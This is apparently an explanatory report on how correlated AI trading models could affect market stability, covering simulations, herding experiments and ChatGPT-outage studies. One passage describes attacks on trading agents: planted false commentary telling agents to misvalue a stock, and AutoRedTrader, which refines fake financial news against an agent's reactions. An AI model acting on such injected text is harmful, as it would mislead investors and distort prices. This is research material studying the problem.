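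All three models made a call on the same stock on the same day 189 times. The calls were unanimous Buys in 97.0% of these cases in calm markets and 95.6% after a fall. Zhang could score 177 of the cases by the end of the record. The average correlation between whether one model was right and whether another was right was 0.96. By the formula for the effective number of estimates, the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent models.

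If three voters are each right with probability p and err independently, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

The models were right 60.1% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right 64.9% of the time. The actual majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, about the same as a single model.

The correlation of 0.96 reflects how often the three models gave the same recommendation, and doesn't show that they misjudged the same companies. When all three say Buy, they are all right if the stock rises and all wrong if it does not. Any three forecasters who always agreed would have a correlation of exactly 1, whether they were excellent analysts or programs that printed "Buy" every day. Zhang sorts 161 of the scored cases by market condition. Of the 161, 155 were unanimous Buys, three were unanimous Sells, and three were split.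 Only the three split cases could pull the correlation below 1.

The comparison also leaves out some disagreement because it does not count Hold answers as calls. For example, it excludes cases where DeepSeek's answer was Sell and Claude's was Hold. Sell made up 27.5% of DeepSeek's 746 calls, compared with 8.5% for Gemini and 1.8% for Claude, but DeepSeek's answer was Sell in at most six of the 161 cases. Funds that followed DeepSeek and Claude would therefore have traded more differently than the 97% suggests.

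The record is better evidence that the models shared a bullish tendency. Between 7 October and 20 November, the Nasdaq 100 fell by 19.7% and Nvidia by 47.1%. Claude's share of Buy calls stayed high throughout, while DeepSeek's dropped sharply in the last months. If many funds had followed Claude or Gemini for most of the year, they would have crowded into the same technology stocks, whether or not the calls were good.

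It is unclear whether the agreement contained useful information. In calm markets, unanimous Buys were right 61.9% of the time, while 53.2% of all the stocks' 20-day returns were positive. After a fall, the figures were 69.0% and 61.9%. There were 97 unanimous Buys in calm markets and 58 after a fall, so chance would typically shift their success rates by about 5 and 6 points even if the cases were independent. They are far from independent, because the 20-day windows overlap and the whole record is too short to contain ten separate ones.

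All of this comes from one author's system, with stocks the author chose and one large sell-off. Models might also agree less if asked a different question, since a score from −5 to +5, as in Chen and Pu's trial, leaves more room to differ than Buy or Sell. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) partly avoids the problem in simulated markets by using a regression to remove what market conditions explain in each model's trades, then correlating what remains.

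### How agreement and inconsistency can coexist

Other experiments found much less agreement. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same texts on several qualities, and the average correlation between two models' scores was 0.52. It was 0.85 for sentiment, 0.32 for integrity and 0.23 for specificity. An investor who uses a model only to judge the tone of news will therefore get similar scores from any of the seven, but the choice of model matters a lot for subtler judgements.

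Even a single model can make different trades when given identical instructions. Barton and colleagues took 280 situations from live cryptocurrency trading, removed the option of not trading, and gave each situation to the same model three times. Claude Fable 5 changed the coin or the direction of its trade in 35% of the situations, and two Qwen models did so in about 90–95%. The inconsistency did not measurably worsen results, because the models' choices were already no better than chance. A model with no good reason to prefer one trade may pick another next time, and forcing it to trade probably makes this more common.

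*AlphaForgeBench* (2026) ran models from several vendors five times each on the same year of Bitcoin prices, with the settings unchanged. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) describes the resulting variation between runs as extreme. Some variation remains even when developers turn off the deliberate randomness in a model's answers, because small rounding differences can change one word and then everything after it. The returns in Wang's backtests also varied with the random seed.

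*Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found both patterns in an experiment with 200 trading agents. Each agent traded $100,000 in simulated money at live prices from 1 to 9 October 2026. The agents came from four model families and received the same instruction to beat a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Ten agents in each family worked in isolation.

Outside the index fund, pairs of isolated agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 held on average only 18% of their money in the same stocks. The figure was 14% for DeepSeek and 8% for Grok. Yet all ten isolated Opus agents bought the chipmaker TSMC, five of them at the same price in the same second of the market opening. Five of the ten DeepSeek agents and two of the ten Grok agents also bought it. The model families may have been more alike than usual, because their managers sent research requests to the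 same set of other models.

Agents can therefore share a large common bet even when their portfolios overlap little. Suppose 1,000 agents each split $1,000 equally among five of 20 chipmakers, chosen at random. Any two agents will on average have a quarter of their money in the same stocks, so their portfolios look quite different. But together the 1,000 agents put about $50,000 into each chipmaker, almost exactly as much as if every agent had split its money equally among all 20. If chip stocks fall by 10%, every agent loses about 10%.

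Randomness protects the market more when it changes whether an agent buys or sells, because purchases and sales cancel out. Barton and colleagues' figures combine these changes with changes of coin, so they do not show how many orders would cancel. Their live agents all ran on one model and could still crowd into a single token.

Communication can add to the similarity that a shared model and shared news produce. When agents could read each other's posts or notes, average overlap among DeepSeek agents rose from 14% to between 30% and 40%. Among Grok agents that used message boards, it rose from 8% to between 20% and 44%. Overlap did not rise consistently for Opus or the fourth family, GPT-6.1 Sol. Fayaz and colleagues had only one group for each combination of model and type of communication, so some of these differences may come from a group's particular history.

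### What mixing providers buys

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how much independence combining different suppliers' models adds. They gave four small open models quiz questions about common misconceptions, each with one right and one wrong answer. Errors had a correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Ten agents running on one model were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten agents with a correlation of 0.40 to about 2.2. At 0.40, adding more agents could never raise this above 2.5. These correlations are probably higher than they would be on other subjects, because the questions were about common misconceptions.

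Part of the similarity comes from preference training, which shows a model pairs of answers and teaches it to favour the preferred one. In an open model with 70 billion parameters, this step raised the correlation between runs from 0.47 to 0.75 and accuracy from 67.9% to 78.1%. Prompts can reduce the similarity. When Begin and colleagues told ten copies of one model to play different roles, such as a sceptic or a subject expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no clear effect on accuracy.

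Mixing larger models improved forecasts slightly. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best way to combine five forecasts on each of 113 questions about events in 2025. The best combination had two forecasts from an open model they had trained for forecasting, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself, but its forecasts differed more from those of the leading models. Leaving it out lowered the team's score by 1.7 points, even after the researchers rebuilt the best team they could without it. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because each could largely replace the other. Aitchison and colleagues used the same questions to choose the best of 101 possible teams and to score it, and they give no confidence intervals, so these small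 gains may partly be luck.

Combining different models helps less when they all read the same evidence. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama decided how bets on real events should be settled. Combining them raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, when the gain could have been roughly 9 points if their errors had been independent. The models often failed together because the articles they had retrieved were ambiguous or misleading. Wang and Saxena (2026) found in *Fake News, Real Crashes* that false information also misled models from several vendors at once. In *Fin-Bias* (2026), however, some models followed false analyst ratings far more often than others.

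A simple vote can do worse than the best model, because weaker models that make the same error can outvote it. On the Colombian law questions, a vote among all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but there was no way to tell from the vote which model was right.

Kim and colleagues found a similar trade-off between accuracy and diversity in a simulated job market, where firms used models to rank applicants. Firms hired better applicants when they used recent models from several companies than when they used a random mix of models, even though the random mix's errors were less correlated. They did worst when they all used the same model. An investor who cares only about returns likewise has reason to choose the most accurate models, even if that leaves the market with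 less variety.

The models' disagreement has not yet proved useful in trading. Zhang tested a policy of buying when a combination of the three models gave a Buy signal and selling when DeepSeek gave a Sell signal. The stock fell over the next 20 trading days after 58.5% of the 53 sales that could be scored, compared with 51.4% for random stocks sold on the same dates. The difference could easily be luck (p = 0.16).

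## Simulated markets and laboratory experiments with AI traders

Researchers build small artificial markets to study what happens to a price when models trade with one another, because correlated answers alone do not show this. They set the asset's true value, decide what each trader knows and replay the same event as often as they like, which nobody can do in a real market.

### A classic herding experiment, rerun with models

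Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested whether language models follow the crowd. The two Federal Reserve economists reran a 2009 experiment by Cipriani and Guarino, in which 32 professionals from financial institutions in London traded an imaginary asset. They replaced the professionals with four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro.

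The asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Eight traders take turns, and each receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time. A white signal points to 100 and a blue one to 0. Everyone can see the earlier trades and the current price. In every round, the traders state what they would do with each signal. A trader who would buy in both cases, or sell in both cases, is ignoring the signal. Such a trade counts as herding if it matches the majority of earlier trades and as contrarian if it goes against the majority.

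A program sets the price at the asset's expected value given the trades so far. In the first version of the game, every trader has a signal and the program sets prices on that basis, so the price rises from 50 to 70 after one purchase and to 84 after two. Traders in this version should always follow their signals, because the price already reflects the information in earlier trades.

In the second version, the program assigns only a 15% probability to the asset's value having changed. It treats most trades as random and moves the price slowly, while the traders know that earlier trades contain information. In one session, the price was only 62 after four purchases and one sale. Those trades implied a value of 96 for a trader with a white signal and 83 for a trader with a blue one, so buying was the better choice with either signal. Herding can therefore be profitable.

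Hansen and Lee (2026) later broke down the decisions more fully in slides with the same title. The figures for the models are averages across all four.

| Decision | People, version 1 | Models, version 1 | People, version 2 | Models, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed both signals | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Followed one signal, did not trade on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
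| Herded | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Contrarian | 8.9% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Same trade on both signals, no earlier majority | 5.2% | 0% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Never traded | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Did the opposite of both signals | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

The models never herded, but the professionals herded in only 5–6% of their decisions. Most of the gap in how often the two groups followed their signals arose because the professionals often stayed out of the market or acted on only one of the two signals. The gap therefore overstates the difference in herding.

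The models' explanations suggest that most of them avoided herding because they didn't use the information in earlier trades. When the price was 62, Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 70 with a white signal and 30 with a blue one, which would be correct for someone who had seen no trades. It would have sold on a blue signal, although the trades implied a value of 83. The two Claude models calculated the value from the signal alone in 99% of their explanations, and Nova Pro did so in 66%. The same mistake accounts for the contrarian trades in the first version, because a model that values the asset at 70 at most will sell at 84 whatever its signal. Llama 3 rarely calculated the value this way, but it didn't herd either.

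Hansen and Lee also report that the models herd when guided to maximise profit by a prompt that tells them when herding is the best choice. With this prompt, herding in the second version rose from zero to 47% of decisions, and the average profit rose from 3.8 to 15.0 units of play money. Herding was the best choice in 82% of decisions, up from 37%, probably because each purchase by a herding agent made the trading history more one-sided while the price hardly moved. A prompt that only described the model as a professional trader, trained to maximise its firm's profits, changed little. Real funds can't tell their agents when to herd, since nobody knows in advance when the crowd is right.

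One variation changed only the colours of the signals. When green meant good news and red meant bad, the models behaved as before. When the colours were reversed, Claude 3.5 bought on every bad signal and sold on every good one, although the instructions explained what the colours meant. Claude 3.7 was unaffected.

### When agreement helps the price and when it harms it

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues first measured how similarly different models trade, then let them trade in a simulated market. To measure similarity, they gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between the price and the true value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five answers per scenario, removed each model's response to the gap and correlated what was left.

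They estimate that the variance of this remainder is 0.021 for a single model and that averaging any number of models can't reduce it below 0.010. This implies a correlation of about 0.48, so by the formula for the effective number, even a very large group of models is equivalent to only about two independent ones.

Pairs of models that scored higher on general tests had more similar remainders. Capability and shared provider together explained about half of the variation between pairs, and nearly all of that came from capability. Sharing a provider made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more providers does not address the main cause of correlated trading.

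The evidence on capability is stronger than the evidence on providers, and it agrees with what Kim and colleagues found for exam questions. Seven models form only 21 pairs, and the paper lists two models from each of four companies, so at most a handful of pairs can share a provider. That is too few to detect a moderate effect. Kim and colleagues, with 349 models, did find that models from the same company share more errors. The remainder also includes sensible responses to trends and volatility, so it is not pure error. Averaging five answers removes some of the randomness that would make real trades differ.

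The simulated market has one stock and runs for 100 rounds. The stock's true value starts at 100, jumps to 120 after a third of the rounds and drops to 90 after two-thirds. Copies of one model trade alongside noise traders, who buy and sell at random. Each copy sees the current price, recent prices, its own holdings and a rough estimate of the true value. The price then moves in proportion to the balance of buy and sell orders. The tracking error is the average distance between the price and the true value.

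The tracking error fell steadily as AI agents replaced noise traders, for all three models tested. In markets made up entirely of AI agents, the error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet scores highest of the three on general tests but had the largest error because it traded the fewest shares for a given gap.

The agents needed little skill to achieve this improvement. They received an estimate of the true value, and the researchers compared them with traders who act at random. A one-line program that bought below the estimate and sold above it would also have improved the price.

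In the last experiment, every agent also read eight market comments in each round. When the comments were generic and conflicting, prices still tracked the true value well. In the other condition, all eight claimed that the estimate was 25–30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. When the true value jumped to 120, an agent that believed the comments would have valued the stock at between 92 and 96 and sold at 100, when it should have bought.

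With only AI agents in the market, the tracking error was five to seven times as large as with only noise traders. The share of orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet. Adding more AI agents made the price less accurate, whereas it had improved the price when the agents had accurate information.

The mechanism behind the reversal is convincing, but the effect was this large because the test was harsh. Every agent read the same false claim in every round, along with an instruction to act on it. Ordinary fake news changes trades less reliably. Ren and colleagues describe AutoRedTrader, a program that writes false financial news and refines it based on the trading agent's reactions. About 69% of its items reached the agent's decision, and 27% changed the trade.

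Each of these markets contained only one kind of model, so the experiment doesn't test whether a mix of models would have done better. But the commentary misled all three models, so combining them would probably have given little protection against it.

### The models in the market and the models that trade

A mixture of models protects a market only if the different models trade. The layoff experiment by Li and Bandyopadhyay, in which Mistral's share of orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%, shows that a change of wording can concentrate orders in one model family. Each simulated market had 15 agents, five each from the Mistral, Qwen and Llama families. After five rounds of trading, a company announced that it was cutting a fifth of its workforce. One version gave the facts: lower costs, a longer cash runway, the loss of a development team and disappointing sales. The other also explained what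 these facts meant and described how some traders were reacting.

The researchers ran 30 markets with each version. With five agents per family, this gave every family 150 chances to trade on the announcement.

| Family | Factual version: buy orders | Sell orders | Explanatory version: buy orders | Sell orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 21 | 0 | 112 | 0 |
| Qwen | 5 | 67 | 9 | 51 |
| Llama | 7 | 20 | 4 | 19 |

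A family's share of orders depends on how many of the agents it runs and how often they trade:

share of orders = (share of agents × trading rate) / (sum of the same product over all families)

Mistral ran a third of the agents in both versions, so its share of trading depended only on the models' trading rates. With the factual text, the rates were 14% for Mistral, 48% for Qwen and 18% for Llama, which gives Mistral a 17.5% share (14 / (14 + 48 + 18)). With the explanatory text, Mistral's trading rate rose to 74.7% while the other two fell slightly.

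The market switched from 54 more sell orders than buy orders to 55 more buy orders than sell orders, although no model family changed sides. Mistral only ever bought, and Qwen and Llama mostly sold under both versions. The market changed direction because Mistral agents started trading. Mistral's agents were not all optimistic, though, since some of those that did not trade gave gloomy reasons for staying out.

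A similar experiment on a company that issued new shares shows that someone watching only the balance of buy and sell orders can miss a change in which models are trading. Qwen placed only 2 of the 66 orders with the factual text, but 66 of 129 with a more interpretive text. Sell orders exceeded buy orders by almost the same number in both versions (26 and 29) because the additional buying and selling largely cancelled out.

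These texts differed in content as well as tone, and the accounts of other traders may have led the agents to copy them. Li and Bandyopadhyay therefore ran a second study, planned in advance, on six new events with 1,500 pairs of markets for each. Both versions of the text contained the same three factual sentences, and one added a favourable and an unfavourable comment on those facts. The comments shifted an average of 21% of trading decisions from some families to others, and 14% in a repeat with different wording. Both shifts are far too large to be due to chance, but the comments also made the text longer, which may explain part of the effect.

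The same families gained under both wordings in only three of the six events, so knowing which models investors use and what the news is about is not enough to reliably predict which model will dominate trading that day. Net buying was more predictable. It fell in all six events under both wordings when the text included the comments.

The researchers also ran markets with agents from a single model family, using the interpretive text about the share issue. After the announcement, markets with only Mistral agents never produced a sell order, and markets with only Qwen agents never produced a buy order. Trading was completely one-sided in only four of 30 mixed markets. This is good evidence that mixing models can keep both buyers and sellers in a market, at least when the models lean in opposite directions.

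All three families were small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may react less to wording. The layoff experiment also can't show an effect on prices, because the researchers supplied enough standing orders to keep the price between 99.5 and 100. In the second study the price could move, but the asset had no known true value, so there is no way to tell whether the price became less accurate.

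### A run on an investment fund

In a run, investors withdraw because they expect others to withdraw. Anand and colleagues studied this with a fund that has 50 investors, 30 of whom can redeem their shares early. An investor who redeems receives 1. To pay out 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, so each redemption hurts those who stay. They receive

payoff from staying = 2 × S × (50 − 1.25 × W) / (50 − W)

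where S is the strength of the fund's investments, from 0 to 1, and W is the number of investors who redeem. At a strength of 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody redeems but only 0.79 if 29 others do. The two choices are equally good when 20 others redeem. Below a strength of 0.5, redeeming is always better. Above about 0.77, staying is always better. In between, the right choice depends on what the others do.

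The researchers filled the 30 places either with Q-learning programs, the trial-and-error learners from the collusion experiments, or with 30 copies of the language model DeepSeek R1. Both kinds made the right choice when the fund was clearly weak or clearly strong. In the middle range, the Q-learning programs all switched from redeeming to staying at the same strength, about 0.56. The copies of DeepSeek gave different answers, although they had identical prompts and the researchers had turned off the deliberate randomness in their answers. Some based their choice on the others staying, some on the others redeeming, and some on the worst case.

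The researchers then added default risk, so that the fund paid in full with probability S and otherwise paid nothing. This left the average payoff unchanged. DeepSeek behaved as before, but the Q-learning programs began to run even from strong funds. Each default lowered a program's estimate of what staying was worth, while redeeming always paid 1. Once the estimate fell below 1, the program rarely tried staying again, so the estimate stayed too low. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, call this the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too.

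When each copy of DeepSeek received its own slightly inaccurate reading of the fund's strength instead of the exact figure, all the copies used the same rule: redeem if the reading is below a certain threshold. At a strength of 0.55, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed because their readings differed.

The experiment tested only one language model, and its prompt contained the exact payoff formula, which an investor in a real fund would never have. DeepSeek also used terms from the economic theory behind the game to describe the version with private readings, so it may have recognised a textbook problem. Such recognition is less able to explain the disagreement in the middle range, because the textbook gives no single answer there. This disagreement shows that identical models can make different choices when nothing in the prompt favours a particular choice.

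### Instructions and messages

The instructions owners give their AI traders can matter as much as the model they choose. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Lopez-Lira built an open-source simulated stock market with value investors, trend followers, market makers and contrarians. Li and Bandyopadhyay say that language models in this market follow the strategies they are given. Copies of one model can therefore take opposite sides of a trade if their instructions differ enough.

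*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reports a stress test by Apte in which shared prompts concentrated the trades of language-model agents. Prompts may need to name a strategy to make a difference. When Hansen and Lee gave their models different personalities, such as a typical person driven partly by greed and fear, the models' explanations did not reflect these personalities.

Agents that exchange messages can also start to act alike without sharing a model, a prompt or any information. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) analyses agents whose communication rules make them defer more to one another under stress. Such agents would look independent in calm markets but act as a group in a crisis. The paper proposes using rules that do not increase deference under stress, or dividing the agents into separate groups. Communication between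 Fayaz and colleagues' trading agents increased portfolio overlap in some model families but not in others.

### How agents that do not herd can still fail together

Hansen and Lee's models ignored what other traders did, while Ross and colleagues' models made the same mistake as each other. The results are compatible because Hansen and Lee's experiment gave every trader an independent signal.

Suppose 100 traders each receive an independent signal that is right 70% of the time, and all of them follow it. About 70 will trade in the right direction, and the majority will almost never be wrong. If all 100 instead use the same model to read the same news report and follow its prediction, which is also right 70% of the time, they will all be wrong together in 30% of cases, even though no trader copies another.

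In Hansen and Lee's experiment with reversed colours, every copy of Claude 3.5 misread every signal in the same way, without needing to see what the others were doing. Hansen and Lee suggest that AI could make investors' reactions to news more varied because the models rely on private information. This would be true only if both the information and the way the models read it differed between investors. Hansen and Lee leave the effects of model monoculture to other research.

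AI agents could still react to falling prices despite the low herding in this experiment. The models had a signal with a stated accuracy of 70%, which made it easy to disregard everything else. In a real crash, an agent has no such number, and the falling price may be the most prominent information it has. Wang's agents sold heavily in the 2020 crash, and GPT-4o expected recent price moves to continue. Neither result counts as herding by Hansen and Lee's definition, because the agents need not have ignored their own information, but the effect on the market could be much the same.

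How similarly the models behave seems to depend on the problem. In the false-commentary experiment, the text pointed clearly in one direction, and many agents made the same error. In the middle range of the fund game, nothing favored either choice, and even identical copies of a model chose differently. If this holds in real markets, shared errors would be most likely when the obvious reading of the news is wrong.

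### What the simulations leave out

None of the trading experiments includes investors with debt, so a shared error never sets off forced sales. Only the fund game has anything like forced sales. The experiments also lack well-funded investors who notice that a price is too low and buy, and their buying would make a shared error less harmful. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that such missing features could make the effects larger or smaller.

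These markets last from 6 to 100 rounds and end before the agents' owners or competitors can react. In a real market, a fund that lost money because its agent believed a false report would probably change the prompt or turn the agent off, and competitors would learn to bet against a model that makes predictable mistakes.

Small changes in the set-up can alter the results. Hansen and Lee cite two other experiments, by Henning and co-authors and by Muntoni, in which language models kept prices closer to the true value than people do. But Muntoni's result depended on the prompt and on the amount of randomness allowed in the answers. Hansen and Lee's own results changed a great deal with the colours but hardly at all with the amount of randomness.

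The models tested are also older or smaller than those investors can use in late 2026. Claude 3.7 no longer made Claude 3.5's mistake with the colours. A newer model might also learn more from other people's trades, so that in Hansen and Lee's game it would trade better but herd more often. If error correlation rises with capability, as both Ross and colleagues and Kim and colleagues found, experiments with older models may understate how often current ones make the same errors.

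The researchers choose how much of the market the AI agents control. False commentary did the most damage when the agents controlled the whole market, so the results matter for real markets only to the extent that investors let such models decide their trades.

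## Evidence from real investors and markets

Researchers can't tell from an order whether a chatbot played a part in it. Nor can they isolate AI's effect by comparing trading before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, because trading would have changed anyway as interest rates rose and shares in AI companies began to boom. They therefore look for situations in which access to AI changed but little else did.

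### When the chatbot stops working

ChatGPT sometimes goes down for an hour or two because of a problem such as a software bug or a power cut in a data centre. These outages are unrelated to the stock market, so they work as natural experiments, removing ChatGPT almost as randomly as a researcher would. If trading changes during an outage and then returns to normal, the loss of ChatGPT is the likely cause.

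*Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that trading volume fell significantly during ChatGPT outages. It fell more for companies that had published news just before or during the outage, as you would expect if investors use ChatGPT to interpret fresh news. It also fell more for companies whose owners included many institutions that trade often, which suggests that professionals use ChatGPT too.

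Price impact and the variance of returns fell as well. Cheng and colleagues conclude that fewer informed investors were trading. A dealer who sells to someone with better information tends to lose money, so dealers move prices further after each order when they suspect informed traders are active.

In the 2024 version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues also used the drop in each company's trading volume to estimate how much AI-assisted trading its shares normally attract. Companies with more of this trading had share prices that contained more information about the long run. This result is less secure than the others because it compares different companies, and those popular with ChatGPT users may differ from the rest in other ways.

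*Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* uses outages to test how quickly prices absorb information. It relies on the variance ratio, which for five-minute and ten-minute returns is

variance ratio = variance of ten-minute returns / (2 × variance of five-minute returns)

The ratio is 1 if one price move doesn't help predict the next, and above 1 if moves tend to continue. Suppose news should raise a share's price by 1%. If the price rises 1% at once, the news causes no further rise in the next five minutes. If it rises 0.5% now and 0.5% later, the move continues and the ratio goes up. The ratios rose during outages, which implies that prices absorbed news more slowly without ChatGPT.

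The paper's theoretical model predicts that market efficiency will first rise and then fall as more investors adopt language models, because their orders will contain more information but also more correlated errors. The outages support only the predicted rise.

Outages also affect the direction of trades. WashU Olin Business School's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes a study that compared investors' trades with the sentiment an AI model found in company information. Retail investors (private individuals) began to trade in line with this sentiment almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, but did so less during outages. Short sellers had traded in line with it long before ChatGPT existed. The researchers conclude that short sellers were already using machine learning, but skilled analysts who read the same information might have reached the same conclusions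 without AI.

Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) found that when models disagreed about a company, its shares traded more, both overall and among retail investors. Evidence from ChatGPT outages supports the link. This fits the idea that a variety of models helps investors find someone to trade with.

Outage studies count a trade as lost even if an investor only delays it, for example by waiting two hours for ChatGPT to return, so they provide little evidence about effects over months. Investors can also switch to another chatbot, which makes the measured effect too small. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026) describes how Lu, Xu and Vulicevic designed a study to deal with switching. The study covers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which together account for nearly 80% of use, from March 2023 to November 2025, and separates failures of one provider from simultaneous failures of several.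 For companies with news on days when an outage lasted past the market's close, the researchers compare each share's return with that of similar shares. Investors have fewer alternatives when several chatbots fail at once, so any effect on the reaction to news should be larger on those days.

### Do small investors trade alike?

Xiaoxue He's *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (2026) uses ChatGPT outages to test whether the chatbot makes retail investors act together. The paper calls this behavior "GenAI-induced herding", although the behavior is closer to model monoculture.

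The study covers 21 complete outages in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with American trading hours and lasted between 16 and 390 minutes. It compares each five-minute interval of an outage with the same time of day on the previous five trading days, for the same stock. For an outage that began at 12:41 on 20 March 2023, it uses the same hours of the week before, leaving out one day that had its own outage. Retail trades can be identified in the data because brokers usually execute them away from the exchanges at prices a fraction of a cent better. The final sample has 1.56 million observations of 2,340 stocks.

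| Measure | Change while ChatGPT was down |
|---|---|
| Retail trading volume | −5.6% |
| Number of retail trades | −6.3% |
| How one-sided retail orders were | No significant change |
| Price impact | −15% |
| Effective gap between buying and selling prices | −4.4% |
| Volatility specific to one company | −12.1% |
| Volatility shared by an industry | −20.6% |
| Volatility shared by the whole market | −27.5% |

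Stocks also moved together less during outages. The strongest common pattern accounted for 11.4% of the variation in five-minute returns across the market, against 17.0% on the comparison days. Xiaoxue He concludes that ChatGPT gives investors similar beliefs, so mistakes that would normally cancel out affect the whole market.

Cheng and colleagues also found lower price impact and volatility during outages, but they attributed both to the absence of informed traders. Later prices can help distinguish the two explanations, because prices should recover only if the investors overreacted.

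In He's data, when retail investors sold more than they bought, prices fell further over the next 15 minutes but recovered within three to five days. The recovery was weaker after sales made during ChatGPT outages, which suggests that ChatGPT contributes to overreaction. But the difference is significant only at the lenient 10% level after three days, and isn't significant after five. The results for purchases don't fit this explanation. Three-day returns were lower after purchases made during outages than after those made when ChatGPT was working (t = −2.79), as if ChatGPT had helped the buyers.

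The evidence for herding has other weaknesses. In the most direct test, retail investors' orders were not more one-sided when ChatGPT was available, though the balance of orders was steadier from one interval to the next. Three other measures showed more disagreement about individual stocks during outages, but they infer disagreement from unusually high trading volume. Two of them measure a stock's trading relative to the market's, so they can rise just because trading fell more in the rest of the market than in that stock.

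The effect on volatility also seems too large. If retail investors account for a fifth of all trading, a 5.6% drop in their trading would remove about 1% of the total, yet market-wide volatility fell by more than a quarter. Professionals who lost access to ChatGPT may have contributed, but the fall could also be due to chance. All stocks share the same market-wide volatility at any moment, so for this result the 1.56 million observations amount to 21 outages and the days before them, and a few quiet afternoons could make a large difference.

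As a check, Xiaoxue He reran the analysis as if each outage had happened a day earlier. The estimated effects on retail trading were not significant, as they should be, but they were negative, with t-statistics of −1.34 and −1.64, compared with −2.30 and −2.40 for the actual outages. Some of the measured drop may therefore have begun before ChatGPT failed.

A longer interruption, Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, gave a different result. Xiaoxue He cites a study by Even-Tov and co-authors which found that during the ban, the correlation across investors' holdings rose and their portfolios became more volatile, while their risk-adjusted returns did not change. ChatGPT may therefore have helped Italian investors diversify. This does not rule out herding, because investors could all hold the same well-diversified portfolio.

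### Companies whose filings AI can explain

UB School of Management's *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift* summarises a different comparison, by Aghbabali, Chung and Huh. They scored companies by how much useful insight an AI system could extract from their official filings for a non-expert. Companies with long, complex filings tended to score high. If ChatGPT changed how people trade, trading in the high-scoring companies should have changed most after its release.

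The study found that it did. After ChatGPT's release, informed trading in these companies' shares fell, trading costs dropped and short-term returns became steadier. Orders became more one-sided, particularly among retail investors. The effects were stronger for good news than for bad. Aghbabali writes in CFA Institute's *Attention Bias in AI-Driven Investing* (2026) that AI-assisted interpretation seems to be making investors' beliefs converge.

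Comparing companies with each other accounts for anything that affected the whole market equally, such as a general rise in trading, but not for changes that particularly affected companies with complex filings. These companies may be larger or in different industries, so rising interest rates or the boom in AI shares could have changed trading in them whether or not investors used chatbots. An outage study largely avoids this problem because it compares the same stock a few days apart.

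The two approaches also produced different results for some effects. Aghbabali and co-authors found that trading costs fell and orders became more one-sided once ChatGPT was available. In Xiaoxue He's outage study, trading costs were higher with ChatGPT and one-sidedness did not change significantly. Both could be right, because long-term adoption can have different effects from a brief interruption, but neither study confirms the other. More one-sided trading may be an improvement if investors who used to misread a complicated filing now understand it.

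Chatbots may also repeat what investors already think. CUHK Business School describes a study of real users' questions by Ecker, Li, Wu and others. Wu says that the chatbots collect and echo existing market sentiment and have no independent influence on trading. If so, a chatbot's answers would match investors' trades even if nobody acted on them. The outage results count against the claim that chatbots have no influence, because trading would not then change during an outage. But chatbots could still amplify opinions that many investors already hold.

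### The same technology on two investor forums

Investors also use AI to write for other investors. *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared posts on Seeking Alpha, which publishes investment articles, with posts on WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum known for jokes and very risky bets.

Hirshleifer and colleagues report that AI-assisted posts on Seeking Alpha contained more analysis and that their tone predicted returns. When more authors used AI, retail investors' orders were more informative and the gap between buying and selling prices was smaller. The study also found less disagreement among users. Authors used AI more when little information was available or when they wrote about companies they did not usually cover.

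On WallStreetBets, AI-assisted posts were more emotional, and the emotion spread to other users. Trading volume and volatility rose after such posts, and returns became more lottery-like, with a few investors gaining a lot and most losing.

These are associations, and cause and effect are especially hard to separate on WallStreetBets, where AI use rose after surges in retail buying. Excited investors may have written more posts, with or without AI, and the same excitement could have caused the later volatility. Seeking Alpha may also attract more careful authors. Still, the difference between the two sites suggests that AI-written content neither always informs investors nor always misleads them. Falling disagreement is also not enough to establish a shared error, since on Seeking Alpha it came with better information.

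### Hedge funds that use AI

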